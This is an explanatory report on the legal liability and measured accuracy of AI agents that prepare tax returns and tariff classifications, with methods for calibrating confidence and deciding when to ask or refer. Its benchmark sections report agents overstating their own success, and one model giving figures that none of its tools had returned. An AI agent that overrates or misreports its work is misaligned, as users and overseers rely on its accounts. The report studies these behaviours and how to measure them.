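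CBP also objected to how the platform connected importers with brokers. They must arrange the broker's power of attorney directly, and a broker who discusses a client in the platform's chat may expose confidential information. Business Law Today's *Customs Business Confusion* had criticized the broad definition of "customs business" before this ruling, arguing that CBP's reading leaves it unclear whether ordinary exchanges of trade data are lawful.

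A licensed broker can still use an AI agent if the broker exercises responsible supervision and control over the work. The importer then has a professional whose licence is at stake, as a taxpayer does when hiring an accountant. But brokers may limit their liability to clients by contract, so the importer should check who would pay for an error.

### Whether an importer may run its own agent

Under eCFR's *Customs Brokers*, an importer needs no licence to handle its own entries, and neither do the regular employees it authorizes to act only for it. The regulations do not mention software. CBP was ruling on a company that served other importers, so it did not have to decide whether an importer can use an AI agent in place of an employee.

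The importer has a good argument that it can. It is still transacting its own business, with a more capable tool, and it answers to CBP for the result. CBP's remark about the document reader supports this, because CBP treated the company offering the service as conducting customs business, rather than the company that built the software. The argument is strongest when the importer runs the agent on its own systems and its employees approve the entries.

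It is weaker when a vendor hosts the agent and sells it by subscription. The importer may be acting for itself, but the vendor looks much like the platform in the ruling, because its system reads the documents and decides what goes on the entry. Two further questions are open or risky:

- Related companies: a parent company may check that a subsidiary's documents meet the standard of reasonable care, but the exemption for this work does not extend to preparing or filing them. A parent that runs one agent for the whole group may therefore need a licence.
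- Servers abroad: customs business must take place within US customs territory. CBP cited this rule against the foreign platform, but it is unclear where an agent "conducts" business when a US importer uses it on a foreign server.

Permission to use an agent would not reduce the importer's liability. When an importer files electronically, the importer or its authorized representative must certify that the data are true and correct to the best of its knowledge and belief, and that certification is as binding as a signature. An importer that sincerely believes a code is correct can certify it honestly and still owe a negligence penalty for failing to check it.

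### Where civil liability is truly strict

In some other areas of US law, even proof of reasonable care does not remove civil liability:

- Sanctions. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control explained in a 2021 advisory on ransomware payments that it can penalize people who neither knew nor had reason to know that a transaction was prohibited. Under the main sanctions statute, the maximum is the greater of twice the transaction's value and a fixed sum, originally $250,000, that rises with inflation.
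- Export controls. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties on an exporter without proving that it knew it was breaking the rules.
- Water pollution. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory that discharges more than its permit allows is generally liable however carefully it operated, though there are narrow defences for some equipment failures.

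In all three, the user is strictly liable for what they did, such as making a payment, shipping goods or discharging waste. Liability for a false statement on the form is separate, and the most serious penalties usually require knowing that the statement was false. So even if an agent completes the form without error, its user can still be liable for the action it reports.

Suppose a factory's permit allows 10 milligrams of a pollutant per litre, and the factory discharges 12. If the agent reports 12, the factory is liable for the discharge, but its report is accurate. If the agent misreads the laboratory result and reports 2, the factory is still liable for the discharge and has also filed an inaccurate report. The manager who certifies that report commits a crime only if they know it is false.

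Overstating a discharge can also hurt the user, for example if the factory discharged 8 and the agent reported 18. In *Sierra Club v. Union Oil* (1987), one federal appeals court refused to let a company escape liability by arguing that sampling errors had made its reports wrong. In *United States v. Allegheny Ludlum* (2004), another allowed a company to show that laboratory error had overstated its discharges. Neither case involved an agent's mistake, but under the first court's approach, a user whose agent misread a number might be liable for pollution that never happened.

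For these forms, the agent should raise its doubts before the user acts, not just before it files. For example, if it is unsure whether a buyer is on a sanctions list, it should ask before the goods leave. An authority may reduce the penalty if there is a record of careful checks, but that does not undo the violation.

### Customs penalties in the European Union

The Union Customs Code applies in every EU country, but Article 42 leaves each country to set its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Some countries penalize customs errors without proof of fault, while others require negligence or intent, so the consequences of the same wrong tariff code can depend on where the agent files it.

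The European Commission proposed a common list of infringements and minimum penalties in May 2023, as part of a wider customs reform. The Council, which represents the member governments, agreed its negotiating position on the reform in June 2025. An agent that files in several EU countries should apply each country's penalty rules and not assume that a shared customs code means shared liability.

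## Find out how often agents get filings wrong

In a 2026 test from Columbia University, the best AI agent prepared 64% of its tax returns without an error in any scored field. Published accuracy on tariff codes is lower, though most of those tests used older models. These figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. The figures depend on what information the agent received and what the designers counted as an error.

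### Calculating a return from complete facts

In 2025 the best models calculated fewer than a third of simple US tax returns correctly. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 51 synthetic federal returns. All the facts were supplied correctly, so the models only had to calculate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 32.35% of returns and 81.22% of individual lines correct.

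Some of the errors were tiny. The IRS requires people with taxable income under $100,000 to look up their tax in a table, but models often calculated it from the bracket rates. Claude Opus 4 did this on one return and got $2,789 instead of $2,792. When the researchers allowed a $5 difference on each line, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct returns rose to 51.96%. Other errors were more serious. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the wrong federal poverty level to calculate a health-insurance credit, and the mistake carried over to the main form.

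Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, tested newer models on returns from the same benchmark, updated for tax year 2025. GPT-6 got 38% right unaided and 66% with web search. Search probably helped because Congress had recently changed some of the rules.

The researchers also had models write a tax program instead of calculating each return themselves. The model wrote a small function for each calculated box on a form, following the IRS's instructions. It then ran the program on a separate set of returns with known answers and rewrote any function that gave a wrong result. GPT-6's finished program got every test return right. Claude Opus 5.5's got 85% right, or 95% when the model debugged the program as a whole rather than box by box. A developer is therefore better off giving an agent a well-tested tax program than letting it do the arithmetic.

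Even a perfect score doesn't show that a program works for every taxpayer. The test returns covered only about 73% of the branches, the alternative paths a calculation can take. The researchers compared 50 of Opus 5.5's functions with the reference versions and found six that gave wrong results for some inputs.

### Preparing a return when facts are missing

Few real users give an agent all the facts. *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, tests whether an agent notices what is missing. It has 3,142 rules covering 63 issues in federal individual income tax. The lab's earlier plan, *TaxBench* (2026), aimed for 500 rules in July 2026.

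Each rule determines one field on a form. It lists the facts and other fields needed to calculate that field, when the rule applies, and the official source. For example, the rules for medical expenses connect lines on Schedule A, the form for itemized deductions, to section 213(a) of the tax code. A certified public accountant (CPA) checked every rule against its source.

The lab then built 55 scenarios for tax year 2025. A CPA designed ten starting cases, and a language model generated taxpayer facts that would trigger many different rules. Running the rules on those facts produced the correct return and a record of how each field was derived. A CPA reviewed all 55 cases and their answers.

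The agent receives some of the facts, a fixed collection of IRS guidance, an empty workbook for the return and tools to edit it. It can learn the remaining facts only by asking a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the specific question asked. An agent that never asks the student about a scholarship, for example, won't learn about it. Each case has a 30-minute limit. A developer can audit an agent by withholding facts in the same way.

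The lab tested nine models and scored them in three ways:

| Measure | What must be right | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Final return accuracy | The final result on Form 1040, the main individual return | 81.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Compliance field accuracy | Fields that a CPA selected for checking, each counted separately | 91.9%, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Perfect filing accuracy | All of the selected fields on the return | 64.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 |

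No model got every selected field right on more than 64.0% of returns. Fable 5.1 got the final result right on 81.8%, so at least 17.8% of its returns had the right final result but a wrong field above it. This can happen when two errors cancel out or when an error affects only a later year's tax, and a user who checks only the refund won't find either kind.

Stronger models concentrated their errors in a few issues. Opus 5.5's error rate on the medical and dental deduction was 5.2 times its average, so users of that model have reason to check any medical deduction closely. Access to the IRS guidance raised GPT-6 Astra's share of perfect filings by 7.3 percentage points. The published results don't show how many errors came from questions the agents failed to ask and how many from rules they misapplied.

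### Working out which rules and forms apply

Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) tests tax research, mostly for companies. In the September version, agents answered 193 written questions, about 60% of them on federal corporate income tax. Tax experts wrote a checklist for each question, with about 24 points on average, and a language model grades the answers. An answer scores zero if it misses any point marked essential, and loses up to 30% of its score if its cited sources aren't real.

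Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 77.64%, but it satisfied the whole checklist on only 49.22% of questions. Requiring the whole checklist is a harsh standard, because an answer can fail by leaving out a supporting detail that would not change any form.

Forms and filings was among the hardest categories. The best score there was 73.18%, compared with 87.97% for numbers and calculations. Agents were better at working out an amount than at identifying and completing the right paperwork, where a missing form can bring a penalty of 25% of a gift's value.

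### Why accuracy per entry differs from accuracy per return

If an agent gets each entry on a return right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance that a return with *n* entries has no errors is *pⁿ*. With 40 entries at 99% each, that is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of returns would contain at least one error. At 95% per entry, only about 13% of returns would have no errors. For 95% of returns to have no errors, the agent would need to get about 99.87% of entries right.

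But many entries on a tax return are calculated from others, so their errors are not independent. One wrong figure near the top can make a dozen lines below it wrong. Errors therefore cluster in some returns, and more returns are fully correct than the formula predicts. If TaxCalcBench scored 20 lines per return, for example, independent errors at Gemini 2.5 Pro's 81.22% per-line accuracy would have left fewer than 2% of returns correct. The model actually got 32.35% of returns right.

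Errors can also recur across returns. In one test by Han and colleagues, a program written by GPT-5.5 got 91.4% of boxes right but only 35.3% of returns, mainly because a faulty formula for the refund line made every return that was due a refund wrong. An accountant who used that program for 500 clients due refunds would have 500 wrong returns. Error rates also differ between entries, which the 99% in the earlier formula hides. The researchers found more errors in figures that depended on a long chain of calculations, and some boxes in the forms they studied were 30 steps removed from the taxpayer's own information.

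A developer also can't assume that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes, because the two may agree on a wrong answer. On a public question about state tax credits, Vals AI found that 11 of 18 models missed the same essential point, which was how New York treats a partner who receives credits from more than one business.

### Choosing a tariff code

Choosing a tariff code takes less arithmetic than preparing a tax return but more judgment about what a product is. *ATLAS* (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, 2025) tested models on 200 US customs rulings, each of which set the code for a particular product. The paper's own open model, also called ATLAS, was trained on about 18,000 other rulings. It got all ten digits right in 40% of cases, compared with 25% for GPT-5-Thinking. On the first six digits the two were almost level, at 57.5% and 55.5%, so the training helped mainly with the last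 four digits, which are specific to the United States. Importers usually seek rulings on products that are hard to classify, so accuracy on everyday goods may be higher.

Lan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HSCODECOMP*, used 632 products from an online marketplace, with the untidy descriptions that sellers write. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5 and could search the web and the tariff rules, reached 46.8% at ten digits. Human experts reached 95.0%. The agent's accuracy fell steadily with each level of detail:

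| Digits | Share correct |
|---|---|
| 2 | 82.06% |
| 4 | 72.06% |
| 6 | 62.38% |
| 8 | 52.38% |
| 10 | 46.83% |

The agent was right only about half the time on the eight digits that decide the ordinary duty rate. Adding photographs raised its accuracy at ten digits by about four points, because some listings didn't mention the material. Running the agent up to 16 times and taking the most common answer made almost no difference, which suggests that it repeated the same mistakes.

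These ten-digit results come from 2025 models, and current ones may do considerably better. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.2% accuracy at six digits on the same products, for a newer model following a fixed sequence of steps. The answer key's code was among the system's top three suggestions 78.3% of the time, so a broker who saw all three would be more likely to find it than one who saw only the first.

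#### When the answer key is wrong

Some of the apparent errors may not be the agent's. Zhang and colleagues used a language model and then a human expert to review the 226 products on which their system disagreed with the key. They judged the system's code better supported for 96 products and the key's for 34. Professionals could reasonably disagree about another 83, and the remaining 13 had faulty data. In one dispute, the key listed a self-adhesive plastic film for phone screens under "other articles of plastics", while the system chose a heading that specifically names self-adhesive plastic film.

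If the system was right in those 96 cases, its accuracy was about 79%. But the researchers were reviewing their own system, and they checked only disagreements, so they would have missed any product that both the system and the key got wrong. The human experts' 95.0% is also uncertain, because it measures agreement with that same key.

Tax benchmarks have this problem too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) corrected 27 of the 300 reference answers in the tax part of RuleArena, another benchmark, because the original program had let a line fall below zero, which the form doesn't allow. The correction could move a model's score by up to nine percentage points in either direction.

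#### Invented codes

A model can also produce a code that doesn't exist. In *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) studied small models that a port could run on its own computers. They found that the models often produced outputs that weren't six-digit codes at all, and often produced six-digit codes that weren't in the tariff schedule. To prevent both errors, they let the model choose, at each position, only digits that lead to a real code.

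This rules out invented codes but not wrong ones. After further training, the best model's six-digit codes still matched the reference labels only 71.61% of the time, and those labels came from another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than from customs experts. An agent should check every code against the current schedule, but that check doesn't show whether the code fits the product. For example, both codes for the phone film are real.

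### How often paid preparers make mistakes

Human preparers make many mistakes too. In 2014 undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, visited 19 paid tax preparers, and 17 of them calculated the wrong refund. In 2008 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration sent auditors posing as taxpayers to unlicensed preparers, who got 17 of 28 returns wrong.

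The official tests were small, are more than a decade old, and used different cases, so we can't conclude from them that an agent with 64% perfect filings beats a paid preparer. They do show that a user who refers a doubtful return to a preparer should choose one with suitable qualifications.

### What the tests leave out

The first gap is real documents, since TaxCalcBench supplied wages and withholding as neatly labelled data, whereas a real user may upload a blurred photograph of a wage statement. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) does test agents on scanned financial records, though they come from an archive rather than from taxpayers. In four of the tasks that the model Grok solved, its figures didn't appear in anything its tools had returned, but they still counted as correct because the grader checked only the final number. If such a figure were on a tax return, the user would have no document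 to show the IRS.

Real users are also harder to work with than a simulated taxpayer. They misunderstand questions, guess at amounts and forget accounts they rarely use. An agent could ask every question that TaxLab requires and still file a wrong return because the user answered one incorrectly.

The main scores also don't account for the amount of money at stake. On a strict count, either a $3 slip in the tax table or a $2,000 credit the user can't claim makes a return count as wrong. Nor do the scores separate errors that make the user overpay from those that make the user underpay and risk a penalty. A study of statutory reasoning has put a price on each error, which is relevant to when an agent should submit. A developer can fill much of this gap by recording, for every wrong field in its own tests, how much the tax changed, in which direction, and what penalty could follow.

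## Measure how sure the agent is of each entry

To decide which entries to raise with the user, an agent needs a confidence figure for each one and the reason for any doubt. The reason matters because each kind of doubt has a different remedy:

- A missing fact. The student's receipts don't show whether a scholarship covered part of the tuition. The agent should ask the student.
- A misread document. On a blurred wage statement, $38,400 could be $33,400. The agent should get a clearer copy or ask the user to check the figure.
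- An unsettled rule. A plastic film for phone screens could fit either of two tariff headings. The importer can't settle that, so the agent should refer it to a customs broker.
- A faulty calculation. The agent gets the tax $3 wrong because it didn't use the IRS table. It should use a tested tax program instead.

A single confidence figure for the whole return hides these differences. Suppose the agent is 70% sure of the student's return. One question could remove the doubt if it comes from the scholarship, but no answer from the student will help if it comes from an unsettled rule. Similarly, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) say in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that any agent should ask a question when a request is ambiguous, and look something up or defer when the model lacks knowledge.

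An agent needs at least two scores, one for whether it has enough information to answer and one for whether its answer is right, because it can have every document it needs and still apply the wrong rule. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested small models and found that a threshold on the first score alone could not guarantee a wrong-answer rate below 31% for any of them.

A developer also can't multiply the probabilities that each entry is right to get the probability for the whole return, because errors on a return are not independent. Lin and colleagues prove that the result can be too low or too high even if every entry's probability is well calibrated. Suppose two credits both depend on whether a child lived with the user, and the agent gives each a 50% chance of being right. Multiplying gives 25%, but the true chance that both are right is 50%. If the agent instead assumed on one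 form that the child lived with the user and on the other that the child lived elsewhere, each entry would still have a 50% chance of being right, but the chance that both are right would be zero.

### Score the agent's confidence

Developers can score an agent's confidence figures on test entries with known answers. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), the developer groups entries with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of entries that are right, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each entry and its result, which is 1 if the entry is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

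Suppose an agent fills in ten entries. It is 90% confident in five of them, and four of those are right. It is 60% confident in the other five, and two of those are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 20 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

For the Brier score, each right entry at 90% adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and the wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. At 60%, each right entry adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.25, and dividing by the ten entries gives a score of 0.225.

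The table compares this agent with two others that fill in the same entries but state different confidence levels. It adds a third measure, AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right entry has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Confidence in the first five entries (four right) | Confidence in the other five (two right) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
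|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 40% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

The agent that gives every entry 60% confidence has a perfect ECE but the worst Brier score, because the Brier score measures both calibration and how well an agent separates right entries from wrong ones.

Ten entries are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to judge a real agent. The ECE also depends on how the developer groups the entries, and Lin and colleagues warn that the grouping can change which method looks best.

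### Get a confidence figure

#### Asking the model for a probability

After the agent fills in an entry, the developer's software can show the model the entry and its source, and ask for the probability that the entry is correct. This works with any model and adds one short reply per entry. The software can also ask whether the entry is true or false and read the probability the model assigns to the word "True", but this requires access to the model's word probabilities.

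Models tend to state high, round confidence figures, which change with the wording of the question. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89%, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.50.

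Even when an agent's confidence figures are too high, their order can be useful. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored models on how well they ranked useful answers above costly mistakes. For all five models it compared, ranking the answers by stated confidence raised the score by 2.9 to 6.5 points out of 100.

The developer can then use past results to correct the figures. If only 70% of the entries that the agent marked 95% were right, the software should treat 95% as 70%. This doesn't change how the entries rank by confidence, so it can't help if the agent is as confident in its wrong entries as in its right ones.

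#### Comparing repeated answers

The developer can also run the same task several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and use the share of runs that gave the most common answer as the confidence. If four of five runs give $38,400 for a wage figure, the confidence is 80%. Five runs cost about five times as much as one, so the developer may be able to afford them for a doubtful entry but not for the whole return.

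This method detects uncertainty only when it makes the answers vary. If the receipts don't show a scholarship, all five runs may assume there wasn't one, and the agent will report 100% confidence in a guess. Lei and colleagues tested agreement across five samples on two small open models, and the change in score ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.2.

Checking for agreement can also discard good answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), four leading models answered 4,326 factual questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. This reduced errors in all four, but also reduced the number of correct answers.

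#### Reading the model's internal states

A probe is a small program that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. To train one, the developer has the model fill in many entries whose correct answers are known and records its activity during each. The developer then fits the probe to tell right entries from wrong ones. Running the probe on a new entry takes almost no computation, but the developer needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell closed models rarely give.

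*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence and word probabilities each captured only part of the information about confidence inside a model, so a probe has more information to draw on. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) used probes to predict whether agents would succeed at multi-step tasks in Bash, SQL and Python. Across three open models, the probes did better than methods that use only the model's output.

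A probe may not work on tasks outside its training data. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether probes trained on factual questions can predict correct actions in long tasks with tools. The developer of a tax agent should therefore train the probe on tax entries.

Other methods estimate confidence from the agent's whole run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), from Salesforce AI Research, fits a simple model to features of the run, such as how stable the agent's behavior was. This method beat strong alternatives on eight benchmarks.

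#### Setting a threshold from past errors

Conformal methods turn confidence figures into a rule with a known error rate. Suppose a broker has 99 past shipments with confirmed tariff codes, and wants the agent to produce a short list that contains the right code at least 90% of the time:

1. For each past shipment, the broker records how much confidence the agent gave to the correct code.
2. The broker sorts the 99 figures from highest to lowest and takes the 90th. Suppose it is 15%.
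3. For each new shipment, the agent lists every code to which it gives at least 15%.

If the new shipments resemble the old ones, the list will include the right code at least 90% of the time. When the list has three codes, the broker can see which ones the agent couldn't rule out. The calculation takes little compute, but confirming the codes of past shipments may take a lot of work.

The guarantee is an average over all shipments, so lists with only one code may be right less than 90% of the time. It can also fail when new cases differ from the old ones, for example after a tariff change. Long tasks are also a problem because each step depends on earlier ones, while the method assumes that cases are interchangeable.

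A related method limits the error rate among the entries the agent fills in without asking. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) sets the limit at the cost of abstaining, which here means asking the user, divided by the cost of an error. If a question costs the user $10 of time and an error costs $200, the limit is 5%.

### Overconfidence about finished work

Agents are often badly overconfident about their finished work. The clearest evidence comes from coding, where automatic tests can show whether the work is right. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes averaging 107 lines. Another agent running on the same model then inspected each finished change, without seeing the test results, and estimated the chance that it worked.

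| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three overestimated their success by at least 34 percentage points. Seeing the finished work did not help them tell good changes from bad ones, and may have made them slightly worse at it, though the differences could be due to chance. On one task where the change failed, the estimated chance of success rose from 45% before the work to 82% after it. A tax return with every box filled in could make a reviewing agent overconfident in the same way.

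The researchers then told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, while the cost rose from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount on good and bad work, so looking for bugs didn't help it tell them apart. Correcting its original estimates against actual results brought the ECE down to 0.01. The other two models lowered their estimates more on bad work, though this too could be chance. A developer could tell a reviewing agent to look for wrong entries and missing forms, then test whether its estimates improve.

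Agreement between models was a poor sign of accuracy. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

A drop in confidence during a task did not reliably predict failure either. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell on 97% of tasks, and by similar amounts whether it succeeded or failed.

Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Averaging over all stages also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the task, so a developer should measure confidence separately just before submission.

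*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) had agents predict their own scores on long, specialized tasks. The agents overestimated their scores on average, but by less when they had more information. Repeated runs of the same setup often differed in whether the agent finished, and comparing setups reliably took about five runs of each.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that an agent's confidence should predict whether the whole task will succeed, because many tasks can be completed in several ways, with no single correct step. Most entries in a filing do have a single correct value, so a developer can score the agent's confidence in each entry as well as in the whole return.

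None of these experiments involved a filing, and newer models have replaced the ones that Kaddour and colleagues tested. A current tax agent may be much more or less overconfident than those models were. A developer can measure this by recording the agent's confidence in each field of a test return and comparing it with how often the entries match the answer key.

### Whether a stated penalty makes models abstain

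A developer could try writing the penalty for an error into the agent's instructions and letting the agent decide when to abstain. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and abstaining earns nothing. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering is worthwhile when *p* − λ(1 − *p*) ≥ 0, or *p* ≥ λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 90% for 9 points, and about 99% for 100 points.

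Wang and colleagues tested whether models follow this logic. Using their RiskEval framework, they gave ten models penalties from 0.1 to 100 points on three sets of questions. The models kept answering almost every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise describes leading models as "effectively penalty-blind".

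The researchers then applied the formula outside the model, using the confidence the model had stated. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of at least 10 points, this raised GPT-5 mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models still scored below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. Their stated confidence was too high for even the right formula to work well.

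Other studies did find that models respond to instructions about abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues told four models to choose an answer, rate their confidence and abstain if it was below a stated threshold. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. In a separate test on one of them, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers boosted the model's internal signals of confidence, and it abstained less. *I-CALM* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini made fewer errors on the questions they answered when the instructions offered a reward for abstaining.

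However, these responses are imprecise. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions in Kumaran and colleagues' test even when the threshold was only 10%. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested also abstained more at higher thresholds, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they scored worse than if they had never answered.

Moon's own experiment, on 12 versions of small open models, suggests that a prompt's wording can affect abstention more than the stakes do. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A developer who saw only the 91% rate might wrongly conclude that the models were responding to the risk.

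Current models also differ greatly in how readily they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each.

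More reasoning can make a model more accurate but worse at recognizing when it should refuse to answer. Half the questions in UtilityBench call for a refusal, for instance because they leave out necessary information. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna got 61% of the answerable questions right and correctly refused 79% of the others. At its highest reasoning setting, it got 77% of the answerable questions right but correctly refused only 63% of the others. On a tax return, that could mean fewer calculation errors but more guesses about missing facts.

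Developers should therefore keep the decision rule in ordinary software, which compares a corrected confidence figure with the threshold. To make the correction, they will need test entries with known answers. In one of Moon's tests, at a threshold of 75%, a rule fitted to 100 known answers did worse than always abstaining, while one fitted to 200 did better. The test entries must also be similar to the ones the agent will handle. A rule that Moon fitted to one set of trivia questions did worse than always abstaining when it was applied to another set.

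## Choose between submitting, asking and referring

An agent should ask about a doubtful entry when the loss it expects to prevent is larger than the cost of asking. Four quantities decide this:

- *e*, the chance that the entry is wrong, taken from the agent's corrected confidence figures
- *L*, the loss the user would avoid if the entry were right
- *c*, the cost of asking, which is mostly the user's time
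- *r*, the chance that asking corrects the entry if it is wrong

If the agent submits without asking, the user's expected loss is *eL*. If it asks, the user pays *c* and any error remains with probability 1 − *r*, so the expected cost is *c* + *e*(1 − *r*)*L*. Asking is cheaper when *eL* > *c* + *e*(1 − *r*)*L*, which simplifies to *e* > *c*/(*rL*).

On a $6,000 underpayment, *L* is the $1,200 penalty. It excludes the tax, which the user owes whether or not the agent asks. Interest would raise *L* a little, but the example below leaves interest out.

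### A $6,000 underpayment

Suppose an error in one entry on a freelancer's return would understate the tax by $6,000, and answering a question would take $10 worth of the freelancer's time. If the agent is unsure about a fact, such as whether a client's payment arrived in December or January, the freelancer can probably settle it. If *r* is 0.8, the agent should ask whenever the chance of an error exceeds 10/(0.8 × 1,200), or about 1%.

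If the doubt is about a point of law, the freelancer probably knows no more than the agent. With *r* at 0.1, asking is worthwhile only above about 8%.

The agent could also refer the question to a professional. Suppose that costs $270 and corrects 95% of errors. On the point of law, referring has a lower expected cost than asking once the chance of an error passes about 25%. On the fact, asking the freelancer is always cheaper, because even if the entry is certainly wrong, the expected cost is $250 for asking and $330 for referring.

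| Chance the entry is wrong | Submit | Ask about a fact | Ask about the law | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $6 | $11 | $15 | $270 |
| 5% | $60 | $22 | $64 | $273 |
| 15% | $180 | $46 | $172 | $279 |
| 40% | $480 | $106 | $442 | $294 |

### What moves the thresholds

The formula assumes that asking a question never increases the chance of error, but a user may answer wrongly and lead the agent to change a correct entry. If the freelancer's answers about the law did this 5% of the time, asking about the law would never be the best choice. The agent should then submit when the chance of error is below about 24% and refer when it is higher.

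Whether a referral is worth its fee also depends on how many doubts it settles. Suppose a return has three unrelated points of law, each with a 10% chance of a $1,200 penalty, and a professional charges $270 to review the whole return. No single point justifies that fee. But the expected cost of all three is $360 if the agent submits the return and $354 if it asks about each point. Referring the return lowers the expected cost to $288, including the fee.

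Losses can also combine, because the $5,000 threshold for a substantial understatement applies to the whole return. Two mistakes of $3,000 each, made despite taking care, might bring no penalty separately, but together they could cost $1,200. An agent that estimated the penalty for each entry separately would miss this cost.

A deadline can make a referral more expensive. If the freelancer still owes $4,000 and has no extension, a referral that makes the return a few days late adds a $200 penalty to the $270 fee. In that case, the agent should refer the point of law only if the chance of error is above about 45%. With an extension to file, the extra cost drops to $20 for the first month.

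Some questions are worth asking almost every user. Jinming Zhang's missing form for foreign gifts led to an initial penalty of $71,777. If that were the typical loss and asking about gifts from abroad cost $10 per user, the question would be worth asking if more than about one user in 7,200 needed the form and would otherwise miss it.

The agent should also readily refer questions about tariff codes. In the earlier customs example, the usual range for negligence started at $5,000. At that loss, referring to a broker for $270 is better than asking the importer about a point of law if the chance that the code is wrong is above about 6%. Agents have often been less sure of a code than that. If the importer brings in the same product every month, one referral also protects all the later entries.

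Needless questions also have a cost. *Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) tested AI auditors on invented Brazilian companies whose tax filings contained planted errors. In one exploratory comparison, adding an AI agent to a set of fixed rules produced 9 more correct findings and 123 false alarms. The combination cost less on average than the rules alone only if each false alarm cost less than about 581 reais to investigate. A developer should therefore count the questions that changed nothing and use the total to check whether *c* and *r* are realistic.

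### Where the rule comes from

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives thresholds of this kind for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. Horvitz gave each outcome a value, such as opening the calendar when the user did or didn't want it, and calculated the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing. Each expected value is a straight line when plotted against the probability, and the thresholds are the points where a different line becomes the highest. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and acted above the higher one.

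The table for the freelancer works the same way, except that it shows costs, so the agent should choose the option with the lowest figure. Doing nothing was fairly harmless for LookOut, but a filing agent that does nothing can leave its user with a late return.

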